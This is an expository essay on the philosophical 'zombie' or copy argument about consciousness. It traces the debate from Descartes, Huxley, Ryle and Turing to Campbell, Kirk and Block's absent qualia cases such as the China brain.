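# Would a perfect copy of a mind lack experience? Replies that deny there is anything for it to lack

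## The copy argument and the ways to answer it

The copy argument in the philosophy of mind concerns whether experience is something more than the workings of a body and brain. It starts from an imagined copy of a human being, alike in behaviour, in inner organisation or even in every atom, that might still feel nothing. According to the argument, if such a copy is possible, then experience is an extra ingredient that the copy lacks. Its origins go back to René Descartes in the seventeenth century, and philosophers have debated its modern versions since the 1970s. Some replies deny that there is any extra ingredient for the copy to lack. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher writing in 1949, mockingly called this ingredient "the ghost in the machine", and his followers think the only thing left to explain is why people believe in it.

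Suppose a woman with toothache winces, holds her jaw, complains to a colleague and books a dentist. A copy of her does the same things at the same moments and in the same words. The copy's behaviour can't show whether it feels pain, because it would be the same either way. Asking the copy doesn't help either. *Chalmers' Zombie Argument* (Kind 2011) describes the most extreme copies, which behave as if in pain when someone sticks a pin in them, and report that they are in pain, but have no painful sensation.

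When people say someone is conscious of a toothache, they partly mean that the person has certain abilities, such as telling the sore tooth from a sound one, reporting the ache and keeping the tongue away from the tooth. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) sets such abilities aside because he sees no obstacle in principle to explaining them by neural or computational mechanisms. He finds experience hard to explain. A creature has experience when there is something it is like to be that creature, such as when it sees a vivid green or feels a sharp pain. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a brick.

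Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the smell of roasting coffee beans, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, which points out that a physicalist can use the word too. Chalmers uses it to mean only what an experience is like. Other writers mean much more by it, and Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, lists the usual additions: qualia are simple, private, intrinsic (they are what they are regardless of their causes and effects) and beyond description. Someone could reject all of these and still think that a toothache feels like something, so a reply that refutes qualia in this richer sense may not refute them in the plain sense.

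### The argument in steps

Let F stand for whatever the copy shares with the person. It might be behaviour, or inner organisation, or every physical fact.

1. The person has experience.
2. It is conceivable that a copy shares F with the person and has no experience.
3. If such a copy is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
4. If such a copy is metaphysically possible, then F alone does not guarantee experience.
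5. So the person's experience is something over and above F.

Kind sets out the physical version in nearly this form, though without a separate line for the claim that the person has experience. Most people would think the claim too obvious to state, but it has its own line here because some of the replies deny it.

In this argument, "conceivable" has a stricter meaning than usual: a claim is conceivable if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. A schoolchild who understands circles and fractions may suppose that a circle's circumference divided by its diameter is an exact fraction. A proof shows that it is not, so the supposition was never conceivable in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show why the strictness matters. On a looser standard, it is easy to agree that a copy without experience is conceivable, but conceivability is then no guide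 to what is possible.

A metaphysically possible situation is a way reality could have been, even under different laws of nature. A stone that drifted upwards when released would break our laws, but most philosophers count it as possible in this sense. The argument needs only this kind of possibility. Chalmers thinks that a physical duplicate without experience probably could not exist in our world, and he claims only that one could have existed, perhaps in a very different universe. The fact that nobody will ever build or meet one is therefore no objection to the argument.

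Critics have challenged every step of the argument. Some deny that the copy is conceivable. They think anyone who fully understood what pain is would see that nothing could share all the relevant facts with the woman and not be in pain, just as nobody who understands the proof can still suppose that pi is a fraction. Others think the copy seems conceivable now but will no longer seem so once people know more. A third group accepts that the copy is conceivable but denies that it is possible, and compares the case to water. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H2O, so it was conceivable that it was something else. Yet Saul Kripke argued, and many philosophers agree, that since water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Perhaps pain and some state of the brain are one thing in the same way.

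Some physicalists grant that a copy without experience is possible but deny that this counts against their view. One proposal, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the physical facts would have produced experience in the copy too if something non-physical had not blocked it. But this can't be right if pain is a brain state or consists of one, because then nothing could block the pain and leave the brain state in place.

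### Three kinds of copy

An actor can play a woman with toothache for an evening without feeling the pain. A *behavioural copy* of the woman always acts and speaks exactly as she would in every situation, whatever goes on inside it.

A *functional copy* also has inner states with the same causes and effects as hers. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies exactly what has to match. A description of a system's functional organisation lists a set of components, the states each component can be in, the rules by which each state depends on outside input and the earlier states of all the components, and the rules that determine the output. The description doesn't specify what the components are made of. So if each of the woman's neurons is a component, a silicon chip can replace a neuron as long as it responds to its neighbours in the same way.

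For one system to count as a copy of another, the description they share must be detailed enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. Treating the brain as two interacting hemispheres would be far too coarse. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time of comparison. Otherwise, as Chalmers remarks, his sleeping twin would count as a copy of his waking self.

A *zombie* is an atom-for-atom physical copy of her that has no experience. We can sensibly ask whether an exact physical copy could be a zombie, but not whether a zombie feels pain, because zombies lack experience by definition.

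Only the zombie threatens physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the other facts. Kripke imagines God creating every particle and every physical law, and asks whether he must do anything more before the woman's tooth can hurt. A physicalist has to answer no. The zombie is an atom-for-atom duplicate of her, so no physical difference could explain why it feels nothing. If her silicon copy feels nothing, physicalism can still be true, because chips and neurons differ physically and that may explain the difference in experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plenty of physicalists accept that merely behavioural or functional duplicates might lack qualia.

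The lesser copies do threaten other theories. If a behavioural copy could lack pain, behaviourism is false, since behaviourists hold that being in pain is just being disposed to wince, complain and so on. A functional copy without pain would be a counterexample to functionalism, the view that its causes and effects make a mental state what it is, whatever it is made of. Similarly, anything that takes in a live mouse and yields a caught one is a mousetrap, whether it is wood or steel. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Functionalists care about the inner processing as well as the behaviour, so the perfect actor is no problem for them, but the silicon woman would be if she felt nothing.

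Someone who accepts the argument about zombies ends up with dualism, the view that experience is not physical. Descartes thought of the mind as a separate, immaterial thing that acts on the brain. Most dualists who argue from zombies make a more modest claim. They think the woman's brain is an entirely physical object but has an extra property, the painfulness of her toothache, which no physical description captures.

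It is unclear what such a property would do. Her hand goes to her jaw because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier events in the brain. Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The zombie scenario depends on this principle, since a zombie's hand must go to its jaw through physical causes alone. If causal closure holds in our world too, the painfulness seems to play no part in moving her hand. The natural conclusion is epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain causes experience but experience has no effect on anything physical. A dualist can avoid this conclusion by denying that causal closure holds in our world, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence is against that denial.

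### Explaining a thing and dismissing it

When physicists worked out that heat is the motion of molecules, they explained what heat is, and nobody concluded that it didn't exist. Historians, by contrast, can explain the belief in witches by fear, rumour, bad harvests and confessions under torture, without supposing that any woman soured milk by magic. There were no witches of the kind people feared, and only the belief needs explaining.

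The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* draws the same contrast with light and demons. Physicists greatly revised their ideas about light as they came to identify it with electromagnetic radiation, but they kept light in the new theory. Demons were dropped because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is enough like a malevolent spirit to be called a demon.

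In *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the two apart by looking at what causes the belief. He believes that he is wearing socks, and a full account of how he came to believe it includes the socks. A traveller who sees a mirage believes in a lake, but a full account of that belief includes hot air and bent light and no lake. Only the lake has been explained away. The same test can be applied to the woman's belief that her tooth hurts. If the hurting is a process in her brain that leads her to the belief, a full account of the belief includes it, as with the socks. If it is an extra quality with no effects, the account can leave it out, and the hurting begins to look like something that has been explained away, as the lake was.

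Frankish, who defends dismissal, compares the options with those of a scientist who sees what looks like psychokinesis, the moving of objects by thought. The scientist could accept the power as real and rebuild physics around it, accept it as real and explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or conclude that nobody moves anything by thought and find out how the trick works. Dualists treat experience in the first way, most physicalists in the second, and illusionists such as Frankish in the third. Illusionists hold that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, only seems to exist.

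The line between explaining and dismissing is less sharp than these examples suggest. In 1960, W. V. O. Quine asked whether a physicalist who speaks only of bodily states has eliminated pain or explained it, and concluded that there was no real difference. Chalmers, who opposes physicalism, reaches a similar view. Some philosophers say that consciousness exists and consists in certain abilities to access, report and control, while others say that we have these abilities but consciousness does not exist. For Chalmers's purposes, they disagree only about a word, because both deny that anything beyond the abilities needs explaining.

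Quine seems right that there is no exact boundary, but that doesn't make the choice meaningless. Witch hunters were so wrong about witches that nothing deserved the name. People were also wrong about some aspects of heat, but they were right about everyday cases such as kettles. For toothache, the answer depends on how much a person includes in the meaning of "experience". A physicalist has to reject experience if it must be a private, non-physical quality, but can keep it if it is whatever state makes the woman dread her next mouthful of ice cream.

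There is also a reason to doubt that pain can be dismissed in the way demons were. People brought in demons to explain strange behaviour, and no longer had a reason to believe in them once a better explanation arrived. But the woman's toothache does not seem to be a hypothesis she adopted to explain her own wincing. Chalmers argues that experience is itself one of the things that need explaining, so showing that behaviour can be explained without it is not enough to dismiss it. Anyone who denies experience must also explain why it seems to the woman that she has a toothache, and why that seeming is so hard to doubt.

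### Which copies would have experience

The table shows what four positions imply about copies in our world, with a note where other possible worlds matter. The dualist in the table, like Chalmers, thinks that laws of nature tie experience to functional organisation. The third column gives the answers of a physicalist who thinks that experience needs living brain tissue or something biochemically close to it.

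| Kind of copy | Dualist | Functionalist | Physicalist who ties experience to biology | Illusionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural copy | Depends on its inner organisation | Depends on its inner processing | Only if it has the right biology | Not as philosophers describe experience; its inner life depends on how it monitors itself |
| Functional copy in silicon | Yes, though not under every possible set of laws | Yes | No | Not as philosophers describe it, and neither has the original; the same inner life in a functional sense |
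| Atom-for-atom copy | Yes, but it could have been a zombie under other laws | Yes; a zombie is impossible | Yes; a zombie is impossible | The same answer as for the silicon copy |

In the row for the silicon copy, the dualist grants the copy experience and one of the physicalists does not. Both positions are possible because, as Chalmers recognises in his 1995 paper, there are two separate questions about the link between matter and experience. The first is how strong the link is, that is, whether the physical facts could have been the same without the experience. Dualists and physicalists disagree about this. The second is which physical features the link attaches to, and the candidates include functional organisation and biochemistry. Answering one question does not settle the other.

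Chalmers holds that a law of nature links experience to functional organisation, and that this law, like the law of gravity, might have been different. He argues that any system organised like a conscious brain in fine enough detail will have the same experiences. This is a claim about our world, and it does not imply that anyone could make such a copy. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle would be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and the like to realise the organisation that experience needs.

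The physicalist in the third column holds that experience is necessarily linked to biology. If toothache is a particular biochemical process, a machine without that process has no toothache, however well it reproduces the pattern of causes and effects. An exact physical duplicate of the woman would have the process, so it must have the toothache too.

Frankish, an illusionist, accepts that if zombies lack only what philosophers describe as experience, then human beings are zombies in that sense. But he rejects the usual picture of zombies as having no inner life. On his view, to have an inner life is to be aware of one's own states in a way that makes them seem to have a special felt quality. A zombie's brain would do that too, so the copy lacks nothing that the woman has.

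That answers the dualist, who thinks the woman has something nonphysical, but it does not yet answer the biological physicalist. A biological physicalist can agree that there is nothing nonphysical in her and still deny that her silicon copy feels pain, because it lacks a chemical process that is physical and real.

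## From Descartes to Ryle and Turing, 1637–1950

Descartes (1637) denied what all the positions compared above take for granted, that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being. In the *Discourse on Method*, he allowed that a machine might utter words, even fitting ones, such as asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place and crying out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he thought it could never put words together in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even a dull person can. He thought its actions would also reveal that it was a machine, because sooner or later it would meet a situation that its builder had not provided for. He did think, however, that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one.

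Descartes had no zombie problem, because he would have expected the woman with toothache to behave differently if she had no mind. Her heart would still beat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he even allowed for some mindless walking and singing. But she couldn't describe the ache to a colleague or argue with the dentist. Descartes, who knew only seventeenth-century machines, thought that only an immaterial mind could explain such behaviour.

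Descartes had another argument for the immaterial mind that looks more like the modern one. In the *Meditations* (1641) he reasoned that he could clearly conceive of himself as a thinking thing without a body, that God could bring about whatever he clearly conceived, and that his mind and body were therefore distinct. He was already inferring what is possible from what is conceivable. But he imagined a mind without a body, and saw no reason to think that a human body could carry on as usual without a mind.

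Descartes believed that animals can act as if in pain but feel nothing. He began from things people do without thinking. We blink when a friend jabs a hand towards our eyes, even though we know the friend means no harm, and we throw out our hands when we fall. If our bodies can do this without help from the mind, he argued, then light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eye can make the sheep run in the same mechanical way. He found nothing in animal behaviour that needed any other explanation, and concluded that animals had no minds.

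### Huxley's conscious automata

By the nineteenth century, physiologists knew that bodies could do much more without a mind than Descartes had supposed. The English biologist T. H. Huxley collected the evidence in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and dabs acid on its side below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with its foot. If someone holds that foot, it uses the other one. Huxley was confident that the frog felt nothing, because people with severed spinal cords feel nothing below the injury. A frog without the front part of its brain can even jump round a book in its way, and if someone slowly turns over the hand it is sitting on, it climbs over the edge and settles on the back of the hand.

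Huxley's human case was a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the skull. Every few weeks he went into an abnormal state that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. He walked, ate and smoked as usual, but did not react to pins or strong electric shocks. Once, in this state, he wrote to his general to ask for a medal. His doctor, Mesnet, kept pulling away the top sheet of paper, and each time the sergeant went on writing on the sheet below. At the end he read over a page that was blank except for his signature and made corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether the man was conscious.

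Huxley thought that animals have feelings, because consciousness seemed to him too complex to have appeared suddenly in human beings, and other vertebrates have a less developed version of the part of the brain he associated with consciousness. But he thought these feelings have no effects. He held that changes in the brain cause both movements and feelings, and he could find no evidence that a feeling ever causes a movement. He compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine sounds but which does not help to drive it. He applied the same reasoning to people, whom he called "conscious automata". On this view, when the woman decides to ring the dentist, a state of her brain causes the call, and her feeling of deciding is only a sign of that state.

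Huxley's experiments do not support such a strong claim. The frog without the front of its brain will starve rather than feed itself, and the sergeant drank vinegar as readily as water. Neither behaved like a healthy member of its species, and Descartes could have attributed the difference to the missing mind. Removing consciousness in this way also removes brain tissue, so the result can't show which loss made the difference. The frog does show that a good deal of purposeful-looking behaviour needs no consciousness. To extend that conclusion to all behaviour, Huxley needed something like causal closure, a principle that scientists were coming to accept in the same century.

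Huxley also quoted Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist from Geneva, who had come close to describing a zombie. Bonnet imagined God making an automaton that copied a man's outward behaviour and his internal motions, including those that give rise to ideas. In his account, God could turn it into a man just by adding a soul that watched the movements and believed itself to be their author. If God then removed the soul, the automaton would carry on as before.

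In 1931 the British philosopher G. F. Stout attacked Huxley's view by drawing the same kind of consequence from it. He argued that if experience has no effects, the course of nature would have been the same even if nobody had ever experienced anything. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, human bodies in such a world still make bridges and telephones, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism. Stout expected this to seem incredible to common sense, at least at first sight.

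Stout described a world of zombies, but he wanted his readers to reject it and conclude that experience has effects. An appeal to common sense doesn't refute the copy argument, which requires only that such a world be conceivable. But Stout's target was epiphenomenalism, and his objection to it is serious.

### Ryle's category mistake

Descartes thought that the mind drives the body and Huxley thought that consciousness only accompanies it, but both believed in a series of mental events alongside the physical ones. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that this was a confusion. He called the view "the official doctrine" and "the ghost in the machine". On this view, each person has two histories. The history of the body takes place in space, where anyone can observe it. The history of the mind is private. Its owner knows at least part of it directly and cannot be wrong about that part,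 while everyone else has to guess.

Ryle thought the doctrine rested on a category mistake, which means treating something as if it belonged to one logical type when it belongs to another. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. He assumes it is another institution of the same sort, and somebody has to explain that it is just the way everything he has already seen is organised. Ryle also describes a foreigner at a cricket match who can see who bowls and who keeps wicket, but not whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, and a bowler who bowls keenly isn't doing two things.

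People who make such mistakes tend to come to believe in something mysterious. A man who thinks of the average taxpayer as a fellow citizen will wonder why he never meets him in the street, and may come to think of him as a kind of ghost. Ryle thought Descartes had made a similar mistake. Descartes saw that words such as "clever" don't describe mechanical processes, assumed that they must describe non-mechanical ones, and so put a second, invisible engine inside the mechanical body.

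Ryle accepted that there are minds and that doing long division is a mental process, but he denied that one can sensibly add minds to bodies in a single list. It would be absurd to say that a shopper who bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove also bought a pair of gloves. He thought that "there are bodies" and "there are minds" are both true but use "there are" in different senses, much as tides and hopes rise in different senses. If so, materialists who reduce the mind to matter make the same mistake as the dualists, because they too treat mind and matter as competing things of the same type.

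Ryle knew that none of these examples proves anything about minds. Soon after giving them, he refers to the Cartesian mistake as something he has "yet to prove". He set out to prove it by drawing absurd consequences from the official doctrine. If "clever" and "careful" named hidden events, nobody could ever check whether they applied to another person. For all anyone could tell, people we call stupid might be brilliant inside. Yet teachers, magistrates and novelists use these words all the time, mostly correctly, and correct themselves when they are wrong.

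A believer in the doctrine may reply that each of us knows how our own mind is connected with our behaviour and infers that other people are the same. Ryle compared this to inspecting a single railway signal box and drawing conclusions about all the others. Someone who has looked inside many boxes can make a good guess about the next one, but nobody has looked inside more than one mind, and people's outward behaviour varies far more than railway signals do.

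This is a good argument about cleverness, but it is much less clear that it works for pain. The course notes *Ryle's behaviorist view of the mind* point out that the university and the average taxpayer are both constructions out of more basic things. Once the visitor understands how the colleges, libraries and offices work together, he can't sensibly suppose that all of this might exist without the university. But the two sides disagree about whether all of the woman's behaviour and abilities might exist without her pain. If the visitor had asked to see the river instead, it would be no use telling him that the river is just the way the colleges are organised. Anyone who accuses a believer in experience of a category mistake has to show that pain is like the university and not like the river.

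The charge also fits some dualists better than others. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Ryle's former student Daniel Dennett asks who the real believers in the official doctrine were supposed to be. Most of today's dualists believe in an extra property of the brain, not a separate mental substance. It is coherent to say that an apple is round and also red, and Ryle would have to show that "painful" can't be added to a list of the brain's properties in the same way, which the joke about the gloves doesn't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* says that philosophers have abandoned only Descartes's separate mental substance, since dualism about properties still has defenders.

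### The regress argument

Ryle's second argument was against the idea that an act is intelligent because a hidden act of thinking comes before it. On this view, which Ryle called the intellectualist legend, a chess player first runs over the relevant rules and maxims in her head and then moves her piece.

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act of considering what to do guides it, and that this inner act is itself intelligent.
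2. Considering what to do is something that people can do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might call to mind a recipe for soup.
3. So for the inner act to be intelligent, a still earlier inner act must guide it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before doing anything, so nobody would ever act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

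Ryle found a similar gap between having a rule and using it. A soldier who has learned all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still needs the good sense to see how they apply to a particular battle. More principles won't supply it, because he would need good sense to apply those too. People also often act well with no rules to consult. Witty people can seldom say how they make their jokes, and people reasoned correctly long before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic.

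Ryle's argument shows only that inner acts such as planning can't be what makes every intelligent act intelligent. He agreed that people often plan before they act and that they can do sums silently in their heads. The regress also depends on step 2. If the processes behind a chess move are simple steps that the brain carries out automatically, nobody has to perform them intelligently and the regress ends. Many cognitive scientists explain intelligence this way, by computations the person is unaware of. Nobody used the toothache to explain why the woman's call to the dentist was intelligent, so a regress of intelligent acts gives no reason to doubt that she feels it.

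### Abilities, dispositions and pain

Ryle still had to say what makes an act intelligent. On film, a single fall by a clown might look the same as one by a clumsy man, but Ryle held that the clown's fall exercises a skill. A skill is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, and not an event, whether hidden or visible. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, which can be true of a glass that never breaks.

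Human dispositions are more complicated than brittleness because they can appear in endlessly different ways. Jane Austen needed a whole novel of words, deeds and feelings to show what kind of pride her heroine had. Ryle also describes a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. To decide whether it was luck, the spectators look at his other moves and ask whether he could explain this one or would make it again in the same position, rather than speculating about his private thoughts.

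On this account, a behavioural copy of the woman would have all her skills and character traits. Someone who accepted this and still asked whether the copy was really clever or proud would be making the same mistake as the visitor who asked for the university. Ryle's answer seems right for qualities like these.

Toothache is harder to explain as a disposition. A woman with toothache may lie still in the dark and say nothing. She is disposed to groan if someone presses the tooth and to complain if someone asks, but those are facts about what would happen, and the ache is happening now. A glass can be brittle all year without anything going on in it, and it's hard to see how anyone could have a toothache all night in that sense.

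Ryle saw at least part of this. He accepted that a doctor has to ask the patient where the pain is and what it is like. He also held that sensations and imaginings are only a small part of what shows a person's wits and character, but they are the part that the copy argument is about. In the book's later chapter on sensation, he conceded that something was seriously wrong with his discussion and that he wasn't satisfied with his use of the word "sensation". He never claimed to have reduced pain to behaviour, but he left no settled account of it.

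He also suggested that someone who says "I feel depressed" in a depressed voice is moping aloud rather than reporting the result of an inspection. This would explain why it is odd to ask her how she knows, without supposing that she can observe her own mind infallibly. By analogy, "my tooth hurts" may be closer to a groan than to a diagnosis. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the words may be both a complaint and a description, and if they describe something, we still have to ask what it is.

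Many readers took Ryle to be a logical behaviourist, someone who thinks any statement about the mind can be translated into statements about what a person would do in various circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is a misreading, since he offered no such translations and accepted that people have private thoughts and images. Logical behaviourism itself did not survive. Suppose a behaviourist translates "she has toothache" as "she will ring a dentist if she has a telephone". The translation fails if she is afraid of dentists, believes the pain will pass, or wants to impress her colleagues with her courage. The behaviourist must add a condition for each case, but the list is endless, and the conditions mention fears, beliefs and wants, which are the kind of thing he was supposed to translate away. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans",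 who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. Functionalists later kept the connection between pain and behaviour but treated pain as an inner cause of the behaviour.

Under behaviourism, every copy of someone in pain feels pain by definition, which would quickly defeat the copy argument. But someone who believes that zombies are conceivable already rejects that definition, so a critic can't simply assume it when arguing against her.

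### Turing's reply to Jefferson

In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, gave a lecture on whether machines could have minds. He said he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. He did not think signalling pleasure or grief was enough, because a machine could easily be built to do that.

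Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, answered him in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in *Mind*, which Ryle edited. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Descartes had been sure that conversation would expose any machine, but Turing expected that machines would one day do well at it, and he asked what objection anyone could then have to saying that they think.

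Jefferson answered that the machine might feel nothing. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, one can be certain that a man thinks only by being that man. Anyone who insists on such proof ends up a solipsist, with no right to believe in any mind except his own. Turing remarked that people usually avoid this argument by a polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks why it chose a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that a spring day wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the machine points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick.

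The reply works against a critic who demands certainty from machines but not from people, and is less effective against one who asks only for good evidence. The woman's colleague has evidence beyond her conversation, since she has a body and a brain like his, and he knows that he feels pain when his own tooth is bad. Huxley thought this analogy justifies believing that other people are conscious, though he agreed that nobody can prove it. Ryle thought the analogy hopelessly weak because it starts from a single case. But even a weak analogy gives more support to consciousness in another human being than in a machine made of valves and wires, so Jefferson could doubt the machine without doubting his neighbours.

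Turing's reply also concerns only how we could know that another being has experience. Even if we ought to give the woman and her behavioural copy the same benefit of the doubt because they answer every question alike, one of them could still be in pain and the other not. Turing did not claim to have shown otherwise. He said he didn't mean to suggest there was no mystery about consciousness, and that he only doubted whether anyone had to solve it before answering his question about machines.

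## Copies imagined without experience, 1970–1981

Ryle had trouble explaining a toothache that lasts all night, because a disposition to groan isn't something that goes on in a person. Later materialists, including J. J. C. Smart, David Armstrong and David Lewis, defended the identity theory, which holds that pain is a brain state in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. A brain state can last all night whether or not the person groans. Functionalists objected that a creature without a brain like ours might also feel pain, and they identified pain with its causal role instead. During the 1970s, critics attacked both theories by describing copies that had the brain state, or the causal role, but no pain.

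### The imitation man and the first zombies

In 1970 the philosopher Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states "exactly paralleled ours in their physico-chemical properties" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but who felt no pains and saw no colours. If he had the woman's bad tooth, a surgeon would find exactly the same things in his brain as in the woman's. According to the identity theory, toothache is a certain brain state, so anyone in that state has toothache. The imitation man would be in that state without toothache, which makes him a counterexample. He is imaginary, but by Kripke's reasoning about water, a single possible case of the brain state without the pain is enough to refute the theory.

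Robert Kirk, a British philosopher, gave such creatures the name "zombies" in 1974 and turned them against physicalism in general. In a recollection that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Zombies and Consciousness* quotes, he says that in his excitement the idea seemed to demolish behaviourism and functionalism, and that the materialism of Ryle, Smart, Armstrong and Lewis "melted away". (Ryle would have objected to being on that list.)

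Kirk argued that physicalists are committed to what he called the Entailment Thesis, that the purely physical truths entail the mental truths by logical or conceptual necessity. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Conceptual Link from Physical to Mental* gives the definition from his later work, on which A entails B if "A but not B" involves a contradiction for broadly logical or conceptual reasons. If one bowl holds three apples and another holds two, it is contradictory to add that the bowls hold fewer than five between them. Kirk claimed that a physicalist must find the same sort of contradiction in adding "and she feels nothing" to a complete physical description of the woman. If a zombie is possible, there is no contradiction, and physicalism is false.

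Physicalists who compare pain with water would reject the commitment, because they think the link need not be discoverable by reasoning alone. Kirk also had to show that zombies are possible. Campbell and others who used the idea at the time mostly took this for granted. Kirk did offer arguments, but in his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he judges that they fall well short, because they depend on much the same intuitions as the idea they were meant to support. He had changed sides by the time he published *Why there Couldn't be Zombies* (1999).

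### Block's little men and the population of China

Ned Block, an American philosopher, thought that much less exact copies were also a problem for functionalism. In 1972 he and Jerry Fodor suggested that two states might have all the same causes and effects even though only one of them felt like anything. A functionalist would then have to say that an organism could be in pain while feeling nothing. They gave the point only a couple of pages, but Block developed it into a full argument in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978).

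He aimed it first at machine functionalism, the version that describes a mind by a machine table. A vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents has a very short one. (A nickel is five cents and a dime is ten.)

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Each square gives the output and the next state for one combination of state and input. S1 and S2 can be made of anything, as long as they connect to each other and to the coins and Cokes in the right way. Although no functionalist thinks that a Coke machine wants a dime, machine functionalists claim that a vastly larger table describes the woman, and that each of her mental states is identical to one of the states in it.

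Imagine a body that looks just like hers from the outside. Its sensory nerves lead to a bank of lights inside a hollow head, and a set of buttons controls its motor nerves. A crowd of little men lives in the head, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man looks after one square of her table. When the card reads "G" and input light 17 comes on, one of them presses output button 191 and changes the card to "M". His task is small and takes very little intelligence, but together the men make the body respond to everything as she would.

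Block's other version replaces the little men with the population of China, then about a billion. The government persuades everyone to take part for an hour, and each citizen handles one square of the table. Two-way radios connect the citizens to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the state card across the country. Philosophers often retell the story with each person doing the work of one neuron instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does with tiny people and mobile phones.

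He called the result the Absent Qualia Argument.

1. According to machine functionalism, the woman's toothache is identical to some machine-table state, S.
2. When the citizens run her table, the whole system can be in S.
3. It is doubtful whether there is anything it is like to be that system.
4. If there is nothing it is like to be the system, it is in S and has no toothache, so toothache is not S.
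5. So it is doubtful whether machine functionalism is true.

Block accused functionalists of what he called liberalism, which is attributing minds to things that lack them. Functionalists had found this fault in behaviourists, and they accused identity theorists of the opposite fault, chauvinism, which is denying minds to things that have them. Block thought every version of functionalism would have one fault or the other.

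Machine functionalism is easy to criticize because a system can be in only one state of its machine table at a time, while a person can be in pain, bored and worried about a bill all at once. Lewis's version needs no machine table. It starts from a psychological theory and replaces each mental word with a phrase like "some state". Block's toy example is the theory that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. After the replacement, being in pain means being in a state that is caused by skin damage and causes both the cry and another state that wrinkles the brow. Block remarks that someone could easily build a machine that has artificial skin, a brow and a tape recorder, meets this condition and feels nothing.

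Functionalists expect a richer theory to have no such counterexamples. Armstrong, Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker looked for that theory in common sense, and Hilary Putnam and Fodor looked for it in scientific psychology. Block thought his cases counted less against the scientific version, because a crowd could satisfy our everyday platitudes about the woman without processing information as she does. Retelling the case with neurons partly makes up for this weakness, since a crowd that copies her neuron by neuron also copies most of what a psychologist would want to describe.

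### Can we trust the intuition about China?

*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports an objection from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that an adequate table would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 operators. The number is so large because the table has a square for every combination of state and input, and a hundred million sense cells that can each be on or off already allow about that many inputs. Block can reply that he needs only a possible system, not a practical one. But the Churchlands' figure weakens the appeal to intuition, because nobody can picture such a crowd, and our intuitions about a billion people with radios may be no guide to it.

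Block also considered the objection that China would be far too slow to hold a conversation. He imagined intelligent beings so slow that they look almost inanimate to us except in time-lapse films, and who can understand us only by slowing down films of us. It would be odd to deny them minds because of their speed. It also doesn't matter that the experiment lasts only an hour. A glass that exists for an hour can be brittle for that hour, and the system has the woman's organisation for as long as it would respond to any input as she would.

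Putnam had already seen a similar difficulty. He stipulated that nothing capable of pain can have parts that separately have the kind of organisation pain requires, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. Block answered with a story about people smaller than electrons, who build spaceships and fly them to mimic our elementary particles. A traveller settles in their part of the universe, eats food and breathes air made of these ships, and after a few years consists mostly of them. Her synapses work as before, and Block saw no reason to think she would stop feeling pain. If he is right, something other than the mere presence of minds inside a system makes us doubt its feelings.

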